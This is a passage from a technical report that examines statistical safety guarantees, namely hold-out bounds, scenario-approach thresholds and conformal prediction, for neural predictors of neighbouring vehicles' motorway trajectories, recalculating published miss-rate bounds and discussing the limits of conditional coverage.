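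For now, a claim about the miss rate of a motorway network should therefore rest on hold-out data. If the engineers hold out a tenth of their 63,786 cases, a test with no misses gives an upper limit of 0.07%, and no bound computed from training data is nearly that low for a network of this size. Like the hold-out bound, all the bounds in this section assume that new cases come from the same source as the existing data, so they have no advantage for cases from a different source.

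The comparison changes only for very short descriptions. Suppose a fraction f of the data is held back and there are no misses in either calculation. Then the compression bound on all the data beats the hold-out bound if

$$B < \left(\frac1f-1\right)\log_2\frac1\delta.$$

For f = 1/10 and δ = 0.01 this allows 59 bits, enough for seven weights of 8 bits each. That excludes any neural network trained from scratch, but not a simple rule. With 200 recorded cases of some manoeuvre, a rule with two 8-bit thresholds that fits them all has a certified error rate of about 7.5%. Holding back 20 cases for testing gives a certified error rate of 21%, and holding back 100 gives 4.5% but leaves only 100 cases for setting the thresholds.

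Engineers who need a neural network but have few cases can follow Zhu and colleagues by pretraining the network on other recordings and then adapting it through a few parameters, so that only those parameters add to the bound. Or they can test the network on each new case before training on it, so that every case serves as both test and training data. Blum, Kalai and Langford analysed this method in 1999 under the name *progressive validation*. Its guarantee is about as tight as that of a hold-out set of the same size, but it applies to a network drawn at random from all the intermediate versions, not to the last one, which the engineers would rather install.

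## How does a bound on errors become a claim to cover all possible behaviour?

A hold-out test measures a finished network's miss rate but cannot lower it. Engineers can also use the held-out cases to adjust the network until it misses none of them. If they adjust only a few numbers, they can still use those cases to prove a bound on the miss rate. Chen, Rosolia and colleagues did this for motorway traffic in *Reactive motion planning with probabilistic safety guarantees* (2020). They wanted to predict every path a neighbouring vehicle might take in the next three seconds, with a guarantee "in terms of covering all possible behavior" of its human driver. They stated this guarantee "assuming that the training data is a reasonable sample of such behavior".

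They proved a bound on the miss rate. The bound is sound, but it limits something narrower than the quoted words suggest, because of how they defined a movement, a possible movement and a miss.

### Seventeen movements and 21 features

Chen and colleagues cut recordings from the US-101 motorway into more than 140,000 segments, each following one vehicle for three seconds. Each vehicle's path contains too many positions for a network to predict one by one, so they replaced the paths with a short list of typical ones, called *base trajectories*.

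The researchers first subtracted from each segment the path the vehicle would have followed at constant speed, so that a lane change looks much the same at 60 km/h as at 100 km/h. They counted two segments as within distance r of each other if, at every sampled moment, the position in one lay within an ellipse of fixed size around the position in the other. They then looked for the shortest list of recorded segments such that every segment lies within r of one on the list. Finding the shortest list is impractical with so many segments, so they used a greedy algorithm, which comes close and produced 17 base trajectories.

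The network takes 21 numbers as input. They give the vehicle's speed, its distance from the centre of the lane, the gaps to the vehicle ahead and to the four diagonal neighbours, the speeds of those vehicles, and the lengths of the vehicle and its diagonal neighbours. If a neighbour is missing, its entries take a default value. The inputs don't include indicator lights or the vehicle's earlier behaviour.

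The network has two hidden layers of ReLU units and 17 outputs between 0 and 1, one for each base trajectory. In training, the base trajectory nearest to the recorded path gets the label 1 and the other 16 get 0, even if the driver could just as easily have chosen one of them.

### Setting the thresholds

The car treats a movement as possible if the network's output for it reaches a threshold. Chen and colleagues set a threshold for each base trajectory using *calibration data*, cases they had kept out of training. They took the calibration cases in which the driver made that movement and used the lowest output the network had given it as the threshold, so the finished predictor excludes no movement that drivers made in the calibration data. They call this *post-bloating* because it enlarges the set of movements marked as possible.

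The optimisation problem they print has the wrong sign. It minimises the sum of the thresholds, subject to the condition that no threshold exceeds the output for a recorded movement. The thresholds could then fall without limit, and the predictor would mark everything as possible. Going by their description in the text, they must have taken the largest thresholds that still mark every recorded movement as possible.

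After post-bloating, even a bad network makes no errors on the calibration cases. The limit of 0.007% for a test of 63,786 cases with no errors therefore does not apply, and the correct limit must account for the choice of 17 numbers.

### At most 17 cases fix the thresholds

The proof represents every possible case as a point on a line of length 1. Each base trajectory occupies a stretch of the line whose length is the probability that a driver makes that movement. Within a stretch, the cases run from the lowest network output for that movement to the highest, spaced so that the length of any segment equals the probability of the cases in it. (This ignores ties between outputs, which can only help.) A randomly drawn case is then equally likely to land anywhere on the line.

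In each stretch, the threshold sits at the leftmost calibration case, and any new case to the left of it is a miss. If a stretch contains no calibration case, its threshold stays at 1, which the outputs never reach, so the whole stretch counts as a miss. The miss rate is therefore the total length of 17 gaps, each running from the start of a stretch to its first calibration case.

Now walk through the gaps. Start at the left end of the first stretch, go on until you meet a calibration case, jump to the start of the second stretch, and so on. The total distance is the miss rate. If it exceeds ε, then after a distance ε the walk is still going on and has met at most 16 cases, since the 17th would have ended it. The route depends only on cases already met and never on those ahead, so the number met within a distance ε has the same distribution as the number in any fixed stretch of length ε.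 (If the walk ends sooner, let it continue over new ground.) That distribution is binomial, and so

$$\Pr(\text{miss rate} > \varepsilon)\;\le\;\sum_{j=0}^{16}\binom{n}{j}\varepsilon^{j}(1-\varepsilon)^{n-j}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives the exact limit for a hold-out test with 16 misses, so tuning 17 thresholds on the calibration data raises the limit as much as 16 misses would in an ordinary test. With 63,786 cases and δ = 0.01, the limit is 0.044%.

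Chen and colleagues took their bound from a more general theory, the *scenario approach*. It concerns optimisation problems in which every random case adds one constraint, such as "this threshold must not exceed 0.31". If the problem has d adjustable numbers and the constraints are convex, there are at most d constraints whose individual removal would change the solution. Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved that the probability of a violation rate above ε is at most the binomial sum up to d − 1, with equality if there are always exactly d such constraints. In one of their examples, the solution is the narrowest strip that contains 1,650 random points in a plane. Three numbers describe the strip, and with a confidence of about 99.999% it contains at least 99% of the distribution the points came from.

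Calafiore's *Random Convex Programs* (2010) extended the theorem to problems that may have no solution, in which d + 1 constraints can matter. Here a solution always exists because the thresholds can be lowered far enough, so the sum can stop at 16. The sum in Chen and colleagues' theorem runs to 18, which makes their bound slightly looser than necessary but still correct.

A single odd recording, such as a tracking error, can lower a threshold so far that the predictor marks a movement as possible almost everywhere. Calafiore's theory also covers the case where engineers discard the worst r constraints. The failure probability is then the binomial sum up to r + d − 1, multiplied by a factor for the number of ways to choose them. Discarding ten of the 63,786 calibration cases after looking at them raises the limit from 0.044% to about 0.11%. If the engineers instead fix in advance how many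 of the lowest outputs to ignore for each base trajectory, the walk passes ten more cases and the limit is 0.064%.

### The published numbers, recalculated

Chen and colleagues applied post-bloating with seven sizes of calibration set and measured the miss rate on separate data. The table below shows their published bounds and measured rates, along with three columns of new calculations that are not in their paper. Two of these columns give the bounds found by solving their theorem, with its sum up to 18, for confidences of 99% and 90%. The third gives 17/(n + 1), an upper bound on the average miss rate, because n random points cut the line into n + 1 pieces of equal average length and the walk covers at most 17 of them.

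| Calibration cases | Published bound ("99%") | Theorem at 99% | Theorem at 90% | 17/(n + 1) | Measured miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,946 | 0.19% | 0.192% | 0.155% | 0.107% | 0.093% |
| 23,919 | 0.103% | 0.128% | 0.103% | 0.071% | 0.05% |
| 31,893 | 0.077% | 0.096% | 0.078% | 0.053% | 0.05% |
| 39,866 | 0.062% | 0.077% | 0.062% | 0.043% | 0.035% |
| 47,839 | 0.052% | 0.064% | 0.052% | 0.036% | 0.032% |
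| 55,813 | 0.044% | 0.055% | 0.044% | 0.030% | 0.014% |
| 63,786 | 0.039% | 0.048% | 0.039% | 0.027% | 0.016% |

The first published bound matches a confidence of 99%. The other six match 90% to within a thousandth of a percentage point, which would result if δ had been changed from 0.01 to 0.1 after the first row. At the stated confidence, the best bound should be 0.048%, not 0.039%. The mistake matters little because every measured rate is also below the 90% values, but anyone who quotes 0.039% should give its confidence as 90%.

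The column 17/(n + 1) follows the measured rates fairly closely, even though it contains no information about the network. A network that produced random numbers would satisfy the same bound after post-bloating. It would rarely miss, because its thresholds would be so low that it ruled out almost nothing. The bound and the measured rates therefore show that the thresholds work as intended, but they give no evidence that the network has learned anything about driving.

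### Split conformal prediction

In an appendix, Chen and colleagues set the thresholds by a second method, *conformal prediction*, which Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer presented in a 2005 book. Chen and colleagues use the *split* variant, which keeps the training and calibration data separate. With this method, engineers can choose a target miss rate in advance, whereas with post-bloating the rate depends on the lowest outputs.

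Give every calibration case a score that measures how badly the network predicted what happened. Here it is 1 minus the output for the movement the driver made. Sort the n scores, and let d be the score at position

$$m=\lceil (n+1)(1-\varepsilon)\rceil,$$

counting from the smallest. In a new scenario, mark every movement with a score of at most d as possible.

If the new case and the n old ones are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information, the new score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 positions in the combined ranking. The prediction misses only if the new score ranks above position m, which has probability at most (n + 1 − m)/(n + 1), and this is no more than ε. Without ties, the probability of a miss is also at least ε − 1/(n + 1), so the method is only slightly more cautious than it needs to be. Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independence,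 and the guarantee does not depend on the shape of the distribution or the quality of the network.

There is no δ in this guarantee. The probability ε covers both the draw of the calibration data and the draw of the new case. Once a car maker has fixed its calibration data, the actual miss rate is some number near ε, and it lies above ε in roughly half of all calibrations. (The guarantee is also an average over all scenarios, which says little about any one of them.)

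Chen and colleagues calibrated with 23,919 cases, setting a separate threshold for each base trajectory. The measured miss rate exceeded the target in all seven rows. The right-hand column, again calculated for this report, gives an upper limit on the true miss rate, with 99% confidence, if one threshold is set on all 23,919 cases.

| Target miss rate | Measured miss rate | 99% limit for one threshold |
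|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.1639% | 10.46% |
| 1% | 1.0691% | 1.15% |
| 0.5% | 0.5352% | 0.61% |
| 0.3% | 0.3266% | 0.38% |
| 0.2% | 0.2287% | 0.27% |
| 0.1% | 0.1269% | 0.149% |
| 0.04% | 0.0603% | 0.073% |

Chance alone could explain all seven overshoots in the table, without any failure of the theorem. The seven rows share the same calibration data and very likely the same test data, so one slightly unlucky draw can push them all in the same direction. Every measured rate is within the limit for such a draw.

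The excess in the last row may have another cause. For a target of 0.04%, the position m exists only if a base trajectory has at least 2,499 calibration cases. The 23,919 cases average 1,407 for each of the 17 base trajectories, and they are far from evenly distributed. A correct procedure would mark a base trajectory with too few cases as possible in every scenario. If the program used the largest recorded score instead, each such trajectory would add about 0.004 percentage points to the overall rate, and five of them would account for the excess. Chen and colleagues report a shortage of data for some base trajectories. At a target of 1%, the values of d ranged from 0.147 to 0.995, and with d = 0.995 any output above 0.005 counts as possible.

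The measured rate would also rise if the calibration and test data differed, for example because one came from an earlier part of the recordings. The paper doesn't explain how the data was split. If the segments were shuffled first, the same vehicle could have segments in both sets, and the test would measure how well the predictor does on new segments from familiar drivers, not on new drivers.

Chen and colleagues prefer post-bloating, partly because it works better for rare base trajectories. They also describe a third method that replaces the network's last layer with a support vector machine, a simpler kind of classifier. This method's bound depends on the number of units in the last hidden layer and is looser than the bound for 17 thresholds.

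### What one driver did and what drivers could do

Let S(x) be the set of all movements that drivers could make in scenario x, C(x) the set the predictor marks as possible, and y the movement that one driver makes. To cover all possible behaviour, the predictor would need S(x) ⊆ C(x). Chen and colleagues instead bound the probability that y lies outside C(x).

A predictor can satisfy the published bound on its miss rate without covering all possible behaviour in any scenario. Suppose that in every scenario drivers make one movement, such as a swerve around something on the road, only once in 10,000 times, and that the predictor always leaves it out. Its miss rate is then 0.01%, well within the bound.

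No amount of test data from such recordings would reveal this. Each scenario has only one recorded outcome, and the same scenario almost never recurs because nearly all of its 21 features are continuous.

The way the network learns adds to the problem. Consider a movement that drivers make with frequency q in some scenario. During training, an output y that is too low costs $w_1(\gamma_1-y)$ whenever a driver makes the movement, and one that is too high costs $w_0(y-\gamma_2)$ whenever a driver does something else. Here $w_1$ and $w_0$ are weights, and $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are fixed numbers between 0 and 1. If $\gamma_2$ is the smaller of the two, the average cost between them is

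$$q\,w_1(\gamma_1-y)+(1-q)\,w_0(y-\gamma_2).$$

This is a straight line in y, so the best output is one of its ends, $\gamma_1$ if q exceeds $w_0/(w_0+w_1)$ and $\gamma_2$ otherwise. If $w_1$ is 99 times $w_0$, for instance, training pushes the output down for anything drivers do less than once in a hundred times, even if it is possible.

For movements that would end in a collision if all vehicles kept their speed, Chen and colleagues chose a larger $w_0$. This is reasonable, because drivers avoid collisions and the recordings will contain few. But it also means that the movements that endanger the car most must be more frequent to get a high output. Post-bloating compensates for this only to the extent that the calibration data contain such movements.

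### Movements unlike any of the 17

The miss rate in the table concerns the choice among the 17 base trajectories. A driver may also follow a trajectory that is further than r from all of them. The recordings contain no such trajectory, because the 17 were chosen to cover every recorded segment, but the next vehicle may produce one.

Sample compression gives a bound here, because the 17 segments on the list cover the other n − 17. A union bound over every possible list of 17 segments, with an additional ln n because the length of the list also came from the data, gives

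$$\varepsilon=\frac{\ln\binom{n}{17}+\ln n+\ln(1/\delta)}{n-17}\approx 0.13\%$$

for n = 140,000 and δ = 0.01. This is new arithmetic, and it assumes that the segments are independent, which consecutive segments from one vehicle are not. Even so, it is nearly three times the corrected bound of 0.048% for the choice among the 17. Added together, they limit the probability of an unforeseen movement to about 0.18%, with 98% confidence.

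More recent theory could tighten this bound if the engineers built the list differently. Campi and Garatti (2023), in *Compression, Generalization and Learning*, study methods that select a few cases from a sample and whose selection never changes when unselected cases are removed, a property they call *preference*. For such methods, the bound depends on little more than the share of cases selected. *Learning by Compression* (2026) expresses it as that share plus a margin for the confidence level, and *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight* (2026) proves that no better bound follows from preference alone. For 17 cases out of 140,000, the 2023 bound would be about 0.025%, a fifth of the value above.

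The greedy algorithm lacks this property. It picks the segment with the most uncovered neighbours, so removing some of those neighbours can change the pick. Engineers could instead start with driving straight on and keep adding the segment furthest from the current list until every segment lies within r of the list. Removing a segment that was never the furthest doesn't change the list, so preference holds. This list would probably be longer than the greedy one, but even with 30 base trajectories the bound would be about 0.04%.

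Chen and colleagues also appear to have built their list from all the training data, including the part they later used for calibration. The theorem behind post-bloating assumes that the 17 labels were fixed before anyone looked at the calibration cases. The effect is probably small, and building the list only from the rest of the training data would remove it.

### How much does the predictor rule out?

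A low miss rate may only mean that the predictor rules out very little. Chen and colleagues do not report how many of the 17 base trajectories it marks as possible in a typical scenario. The closest measure they give is the average of d in the conformal experiment, which rises from 0.10 at a target of 10% to 0.24 at 0.04%. Higher values mean larger sets, but how much larger depends on how the outputs are distributed.

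Later work on conformal prediction for vehicles does report the sizes of its prediction regions. In *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees*, Shu, Xu and colleagues (2025) used nuPlan, a collection of over 1,300 hours of recorded driving. They took a network that predicts several possible paths over eight seconds and used calibration data to draw a region around each predicted position, calibrating separately for each type of situation. A prediction counts as correct if the vehicle stays inside the regions of at least one path at every time step. The areas below are averages over all time steps and paths.

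| Situation | Coverage and area, target 80% | Coverage and area, target 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | 91.1%, 29 m² | 99.0%, 529 m² |
| Lane change | 82.7%, 69 m² | 93.7%, 657 m² |
| Intersection | 83.0%, 303 m² | 95.8%, 1,313 m² |

In normal driving, cutting the miss rate from 8.9% to 1.0% made the regions 18 times larger. At intersections, the average region for the 95% target is as large as a single lane some 350 metres long, and a car that had to keep clear of it could hardly cross. (For lane changes, coverage also fell short of the target, at both 95% and 90%.)

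Shu and colleagues also estimated how much of each eight-second prediction a planner could rely on. With a target of 80%, which accepts a miss in one prediction out of five, a planner could rely on the first 3.9 seconds in normal driving and the first 1.1 seconds at intersections. With a target of 95%, these times fell to 0.3 and 0.5 seconds. The researchers recommend the 80% target as the best compromise.

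Chen and colleagues' lowest target, 0.04%, is 125 times stricter than the strictest target in this experiment. Picking among 17 coarse movements over three seconds is much easier than enclosing an exact path over eight seconds. But without the set sizes, a reader cannot tell how much of the 0.04% comes from good prediction.

### From a covered prediction to a safe plan

Planners can use conformal regions directly. In 2023, Lindemann and colleagues published a method that calibrates how far other road users stray from their predicted positions and then keeps the planned path outside the resulting regions. The guarantee has to hold over the whole planned period, so planners usually divide the permitted miss rate among the time steps with a union bound. The more steps there are, the more calibration cases this requires. Dividing 0.04% equally among 30 steps leaves 0.0013% for each, and conformal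 prediction then needs about 75,000 calibration cases to produce a finite region.

Wang and Ning's method (2025), in *Conformal Prediction in The Loop*, recovers part of this loss while the car is driving. After each step, it uses a second calibration set to estimate how risky the car's actual position was. A cautious step uses less than its share of the permitted risk, and the remainder goes to later steps, whose regions can then shrink. In their simulations, spreading the remainder evenly lowered the average value of the objective that the planner minimises by 11% compared with a fixed division, and searching for the best allocation lowered it by 58.5%.

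Chen and colleagues' planner recalculates the car's path at every time step and is designed to keep an elliptical distance from every path the predictor marks as possible. Violations of this distance are allowed but heavily penalised, so that the planner still returns a path when no safe one exists.

They tested the combination in 1,000 simulated trials of 20 seconds each, with three to seven other vehicles. There were seven frontal or side collisions and 20 rear-end collisions. Almost all of them happened when other vehicles had boxed the car in and left no safe path. When the planner ignored the vehicle directly behind, there were no frontal or side collisions. Keeping clear of that vehicle too had made those crashes more likely because it took away the remaining space.

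None of these collisions counts against the predictor, because the simulated drivers chose their moves at random from the sets that the predictor itself had marked as possible. At the moment of choice, a miss could not occur. In real traffic, the risk has two parts:

$$\Pr(\text{collision})\le\Pr(\text{miss})+\Pr(\text{collision without a miss}).$$

The theorem limits only the first term. With that term removed, the simulation still had 27 collisions in about five and a half hours of driving. This rate probably overestimates the second term, because random choices trap the car more often than human drivers would, and Chen and colleagues call some of the resulting situations unrealistic. But the simulation cannot show how the planner copes with a movement that the predictor ruled out.

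The bound of 0.048% applies to one prediction for one vehicle. A car that predicts the next three seconds for each of six neighbours, 1,200 times an hour, could therefore meet three or four such unforeseen movements an hour without violating the bound. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their miss rate is too high for real self-driving cars. They add that an unpredicted manoeuvre need not cause an accident, but do not say how often it would.

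## What does average coverage say about one particular scenario?

The bound on the motorway predictor's miss rate is 0.05%, rounded up. It applies to the average over all the scenarios the recordings represent, and in most of them a vehicle in steady traffic keeps its lane. The miss rate at busy slip roads could be much higher, and that rate matters more to a passenger approaching one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit for their conformal bound, saying that coverage in each single scenario is a much stronger property and hard to achieve without assumptions about the distribution.

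### What an average can hide

*Marginal coverage* of 1 − ε means that y, the movement the driver makes, lies in the predicted set C(x) with probability at least 1 − ε when the scenario x is a random draw from all traffic. *Group-conditional coverage* means that this holds within each group of scenarios on a chosen list, such as slip roads or rain. *Conditional coverage* means that it holds in every single scenario:

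$$\Pr(y\in C(x)\mid x)\ge 1-\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } x.$$

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. Ranges with 95% marginal coverage could still be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right often enough for older patients.

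The damage has a limit, because the misses inside a group G are only part of all misses. If P(G) is the group's share of all cases, then P(G) times the miss rate in G is at most ε, and so

$$\text{miss rate in } G\le\frac{\varepsilon}{P(G)}.$$

With ε = 0.05%, the miss rate is at most 0.5% in a group that makes up a tenth of all cases, and at most 5% in one that makes up a hundredth. For a group that makes up one case in 2,000 or fewer, the limit is 100%, so the predictor could be wrong there every time. Someone who drives 300 hours a year would spend about nine minutes in scenarios that make up 1/2,000 of that time.

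Coverage can be uneven even in very simple problems. *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) considers two independent, normally distributed quantities, where the task is to predict the second from the first. The smallest region that contains 90% of the points is a disc around the origin. Used for prediction, this disc has 97% coverage when the first quantity is at its mean, 56% when it is two standard deviations away, and none beyond 2.15 standard deviations, where 3% of cases lie. The first quantity carries no information about the second, so predicting the same range every time could have given 90% coverage at every value of the first.

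### Why no method can cover every single scenario

A predictor that marks every outcome as possible has conditional coverage, but Lei and Wasserman proved that no useful method can guarantee it for every distribution when each exact scenario has probability zero, as with continuous features. When the outcome is a number, the predicted range has to be infinitely long. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) extended the result to a choice among finitely many outcomes, where each outcome must be in the prediction set with probability at least 1 − ε. With 17 base trajectories and ε = 0.05%, the set would contain at least 16.99 of them on average.

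The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a method has conditional coverage but, with probability clearly above ε over the draw of the sample, rules out a swerve in scenarios near some x. We can then choose a region E around x so small that a sample will almost certainly contain no case from it. For instance, if E has a probability of one in 6.4 billion, a sample of 63,786 cases has about a one in 100,000 chance of including a case from E.

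A second source of traffic could be identical to the first outside E but have every driver inside E swerve. Samples from the two sources would almost always look the same, so the method would rule out the swerve about equally often under both. But under the second source, ruling out the swerve in E is always wrong, so the method's miss rate there is above ε, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument works for any movement and nearly any x, so the method has to mark nearly everything as possible.

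More data does not help, because one can always choose a smaller E. Rounding the features so that scenarios can recur helps little. If a rounded scenario has probability q, each movement must be in the scenario's set with probability at least 1 − ε − nq, and nq is tiny unless the scenario is common enough to appear in the sample.

The second source of traffic is strange, since drivers usually behave similarly in similar scenarios. Under smoothness conditions of this kind, Lei and Wasserman's own method approaches conditional coverage as the sample grows. But the guarantee depends on an assumption about behaviour that we cannot confirm from the recordings, and it is only approximate for any finite sample. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility proofs for estimating the mean or median outcome in a single scenario.

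### Large groups are no easier if every group counts

Barber and colleagues therefore tried a weaker requirement: coverage of 1 − ε in every group that makes up at least a share g of all cases. The inequality above shows that a marginal miss rate of εg is enough. The doctor would need ranges with 99.5% marginal coverage to get 95% coverage in every group of at least a tenth of the patients. If the errors are normally distributed, those ranges are 43% wider than ranges with 95% marginal coverage. The motorway predictor would need a marginal miss rate of 0.000025% to get a miss rate of at most 0.05% in every group that makes up at least one case in 2,000. Conformal prediction needs about four million calibration cases to set even one threshold at that level.

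Barber and colleagues proved that, with continuous features, no method does essentially better than this crude one. This is because "every group" includes groups nobody can recognise in advance, such as the scenarios in which a driver is about to swerve without warning. To cover that group, the predictor has to mark the swerve as possible in all its scenarios, and since they look like any others, it has to do the same elsewhere. The proof makes this exact with a long list of cases in which no two scenarios are identical, so any selection of cases is also a selection of scenarios.

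A useful guarantee therefore needs a restricted list of groups. Barber and colleagues propose a method that gives each scenario the widest range required by any sufficiently large group on the list that contains it. The ranges stay close to the best of their kind if the VC dimension of the list is far below $gn/\ln^2 n$. Suppose the list consists of all neighbourhoods, each containing the scenarios within some distance of a central one. With 21 features, its VC dimension is 22. For n = 63,786, $gn/\ln^2 n$ is about 52 for neighbourhoods that contain a tenth of all cases (g = 0.1), and about 5 for those that contain a hundredth (g = 0.01). The theorem leaves its constants unspecified, but a tenth looks close to the smallest group size it can handle. Barber and colleagues also leave open how to compute the ranges efficiently.

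### A separate threshold for each group

If the groups don't overlap, engineers can calibrate each one on its own cases, which is called *Mondrian conformal prediction*. Vovk proved that the miss rate within each group is then at most ε, provided the cases are exchangeable.

He tested it on 4,601 spam and ordinary emails, using 999 for calibration and 1,000 for testing, with a target error rate of 5%. The results below are averages over eight random splits of the data.

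| | One threshold | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, email | 3.64% | 5.10% |
| Error rate, spam | 9.06% | 5.15% |
| Error rate, all messages | 5.75% | 5.11% |
| Messages with both labels in the set | 0.41% | 1.15% |

With one threshold, the error rate for spam was two and a half times that for email. Separate thresholds removed the difference but left slightly more messages undecided.

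Vovk advises against groups with fewer than about 100 calibration cases. That minimum suits a target error rate of 5%, but at a target of 0.05%, conformal prediction needs at least 1,999 cases per group to rule anything out.

Chen and colleagues set a separate conformal threshold for each base trajectory, so their thresholds are of this type. Where there are enough calibration cases, Vovk's theorem therefore guarantees that the predictor misses at most a share ε of the drivers who make a given movement, which is stronger than the marginal guarantee they state. A predictor that always leaves out one rare movement could satisfy the marginal guarantee but not the stronger one.

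The stronger guarantee can make predictions less informative for rare movements. Chen and colleagues say these movements explain why d varies so widely at a target of 1%, from 0.147 to 0.995. With d at 0.995, the predictor could hardly ever rule the movement out. At this target, the single worst-predicted case sets the threshold for any base trajectory with 99 to 198 calibration cases.

A movement that drivers make once in 2,000 cases would appear about 70 times in all 140,000 segments. Even if all 70 were available for calibration, the lowest achievable target for that movement would be 1.4%. Collecting 1,999 examples would take about four million recorded cases, as many as the crude method needs. Still, with separate calibration the shortage affects only the rare movement, and the thresholds for common movements stay tight.

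### Groups that overlap

A scenario can involve rain, a lorry and a slip road at once. Ten such yes-or-no properties give 1,024 combinations, and Mondrian calibration of every combination at 0.05% would need about two million cases, even if the cases were spread evenly across the combinations.

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, avoid this by calibrating for all the groups together. They start from the fact that conditional coverage of exactly 1 − ε is equivalent to

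$$\mathbb E\big[f(x)\,(\mathbf 1\{y\in C(x)\}-(1-\varepsilon))\big]=0\quad\text{for every function } f,$$

where the indicator is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. Requiring this only for constant f gives marginal coverage. If f can also be 1 inside a chosen group and 0 outside, the result is coverage in that group, and the groups may overlap. Other choices of f give coverage for reweighted traffic, for example with twice as many lorries, as long as drivers behave as before in any given scenario.

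For a list of K groups, the version of their method without randomisation guarantees

$$1-\varepsilon\le\text{coverage in } G\le 1-\varepsilon+\frac{K}{(n+1)\,P(G)}.$$

The ten properties give 20 groups, a "yes" group and a "no" group for each property. With 63,786 calibration cases and a group that makes up 1% of them, the last term is 3.1 percentage points. For a target miss rate of 10%, coverage in that group would be between 90% and 93.1%, which is useful. For a target of 0.05%, the upper limit exceeds 100%, so the theorem no longer shows that the predictor rules anything out in that group. Reducing the last term to 0.05 points would take about four million calibration cases.

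Gibbs and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with a single feature, using a 90% coverage target and 55 overlapping intervals as the groups. Ordinary split conformal prediction produced a band of constant width that had the right coverage only on average. Their randomised method produced a band that adapted to the scatter of the data and also had the right coverage within the groups. For much richer families of f, exact coverage is impossible, but the method can estimate its coverage under a given reweighting.

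### Types of situation in real driving

Shu and colleagues also used separate calibration to draw regions for each type of driving situation. For roundabouts, a fourth type, targets of 80%, 90% and 95% gave coverages of 84.8%, 92.8% and 96.5%, with regions averaging 41, 118 and 390 m². For lane changes, coverage fell short of the 90% target by 1.7 percentage points and of the 95% target by 1.3.

They don't report how many calibration cases each type had, so it is hard to tell whether the shortfall was bad luck. With about 280 cases, the coverage of ordinary split conformal prediction at 95% would vary by 1.3 percentage points from one calibration to the next, which is the size of the shortfall. Another possible cause is that the calibration and the test count errors differently. At each moment, and separately for each direction, the calibration compares the vehicle's position with the nearest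 predicted path, whereas the test requires one path to fit for the whole eight seconds.

These results also depend on how Shu and colleagues defined the groups. Their "roundabout" type consists of two nuPlan labels for pick-up and drop-off areas, so the numbers may not apply to roundabouts. "Normal driving" includes stationary vehicles. If half the cases in that type were stationary and never missed, the 1.0% miss rate at the 95% target would be 2.0% for moving vehicles. Group-conditional coverage is still an average within each group, so a badly chosen group can hide differences between scenarios as much as the overall figure does.

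### Confidence in the sample at hand

The conformal guarantee has no δ and is also an average over calibration samples. Vovk showed how to get a guarantee for the actual sample. The threshold is the kth-worst score, where k = ⌊ε(n + 1)⌋, and the limit on the true miss rate is the same as after a hold-out test with k − 1 misses. With 23,919 calibration cases, one threshold and a target of 0.05%, k is 11, and the true miss rate exceeds 0.05% in up to 35% of calibrations. With 99% confidence, it is at most 0.084%. To be 99% confident of 0.05%, the engineers would have to use the fifth-worst score, which corresponds to a target of 0.021%. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes research on such guarantees as increasingly popular.

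Engineers can get this confidence for every group at once by dividing δ among the groups, as Park and colleagues did with their bins. Engineers need about 14,900 calibration cases per movement to guarantee a miss rate of at most 0.05% in each of the 17 movements with 99% confidence overall, even if they use the lowest output as the threshold. That is about 253,000 cases in total if all movements are equally common, and far more if they are not. Vovk points out that neither this guarantee nor the hold-out bound is conditional on the individual case.

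### From one prediction to an hour of driving

With ten neighbouring vehicles instead of six, the motorway car makes 12,000 predictions an hour, so at a miss rate of 0.05% the expected number of misses is six an hour. This holds even if the misses depend on each other, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values.

By the union bound, the probability of at least one miss is at most the number of predictions times ε. This gives 0.5% for ten vehicles at one moment, but 600% for a whole hour, which is vacuous. If the misses were independent, the probability for the hour would be 99.8%. Using the union bound to keep the probability of any miss in an hour below 1% requires a miss rate of 0.000083% per prediction. Establishing that rate with 99% confidence, with 17 thresholds set by post-bloating, would take about 34 million calibration cases.

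The union bound is loose when misses coincide, because it counts each one separately. Engineers can instead score each scene by its worst-predicted vehicle and calibrate on that score, so that one threshold covers all ten vehicles at once. However, each scene then counts as only one calibration case, however many vehicles it contains. Shu and colleagues' method similarly calibrates the time steps of a prediction together.

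Whether misses cluster also affects how dangerous they are. A car can often cope with one unexpected movement by steering or braking into free space, but not if a second neighbour moves into that space at the same moment. If ten neighbours together average six misses an hour and the misses are independent, two or more occur together about once in 74 hours. If all ten misses always occur together, for instance because everyone swerves around the same debris, the average is still six an hour, but a joint miss happens about once every 100 minutes.

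Misses can also cluster in time, because a car that enters a difficult kind of scenario, such as a long stretch of roadworks, may stay in it for a while. The car could drive for 1,999 hours without a miss, get all 12,000 predictions wrong in the next hour, and still have a miss rate of 0.05%.

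## What can a sample say about events too rare to appear in it?

A car whose predictor misses once in 2,000 predictions would meet several unforeseen movements an hour. In *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021) argue that a safe car needs a miss rate closer to one in a hundred million, and that no realistic amount of recorded driving can establish a rate that low. They assume that new traffic comes from the same source as the recordings, so the problem would exist even if traffic never changed.

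The target violation rate depends on how often a car plans. If each ten-second plan is safe with probability 99.9%, a safety violation happens about every three hours. Cheng and colleagues estimate that human drivers' violation rate is below 10⁻⁷ per ten seconds, and they ask for 10⁻⁸. Among the prediction methods they surveyed, the lowest rate used was 10⁻³, and some went no lower than 0.05. Chen and colleagues' bound of 0.048% is lower than any of these but still 48,000 times the target.

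One objection is that not every miss causes a collision. If only one miss in a hundred did, a miss rate of 10⁻⁶ would mean a collision rate of 10⁻⁸.

### Where models of human driving fail

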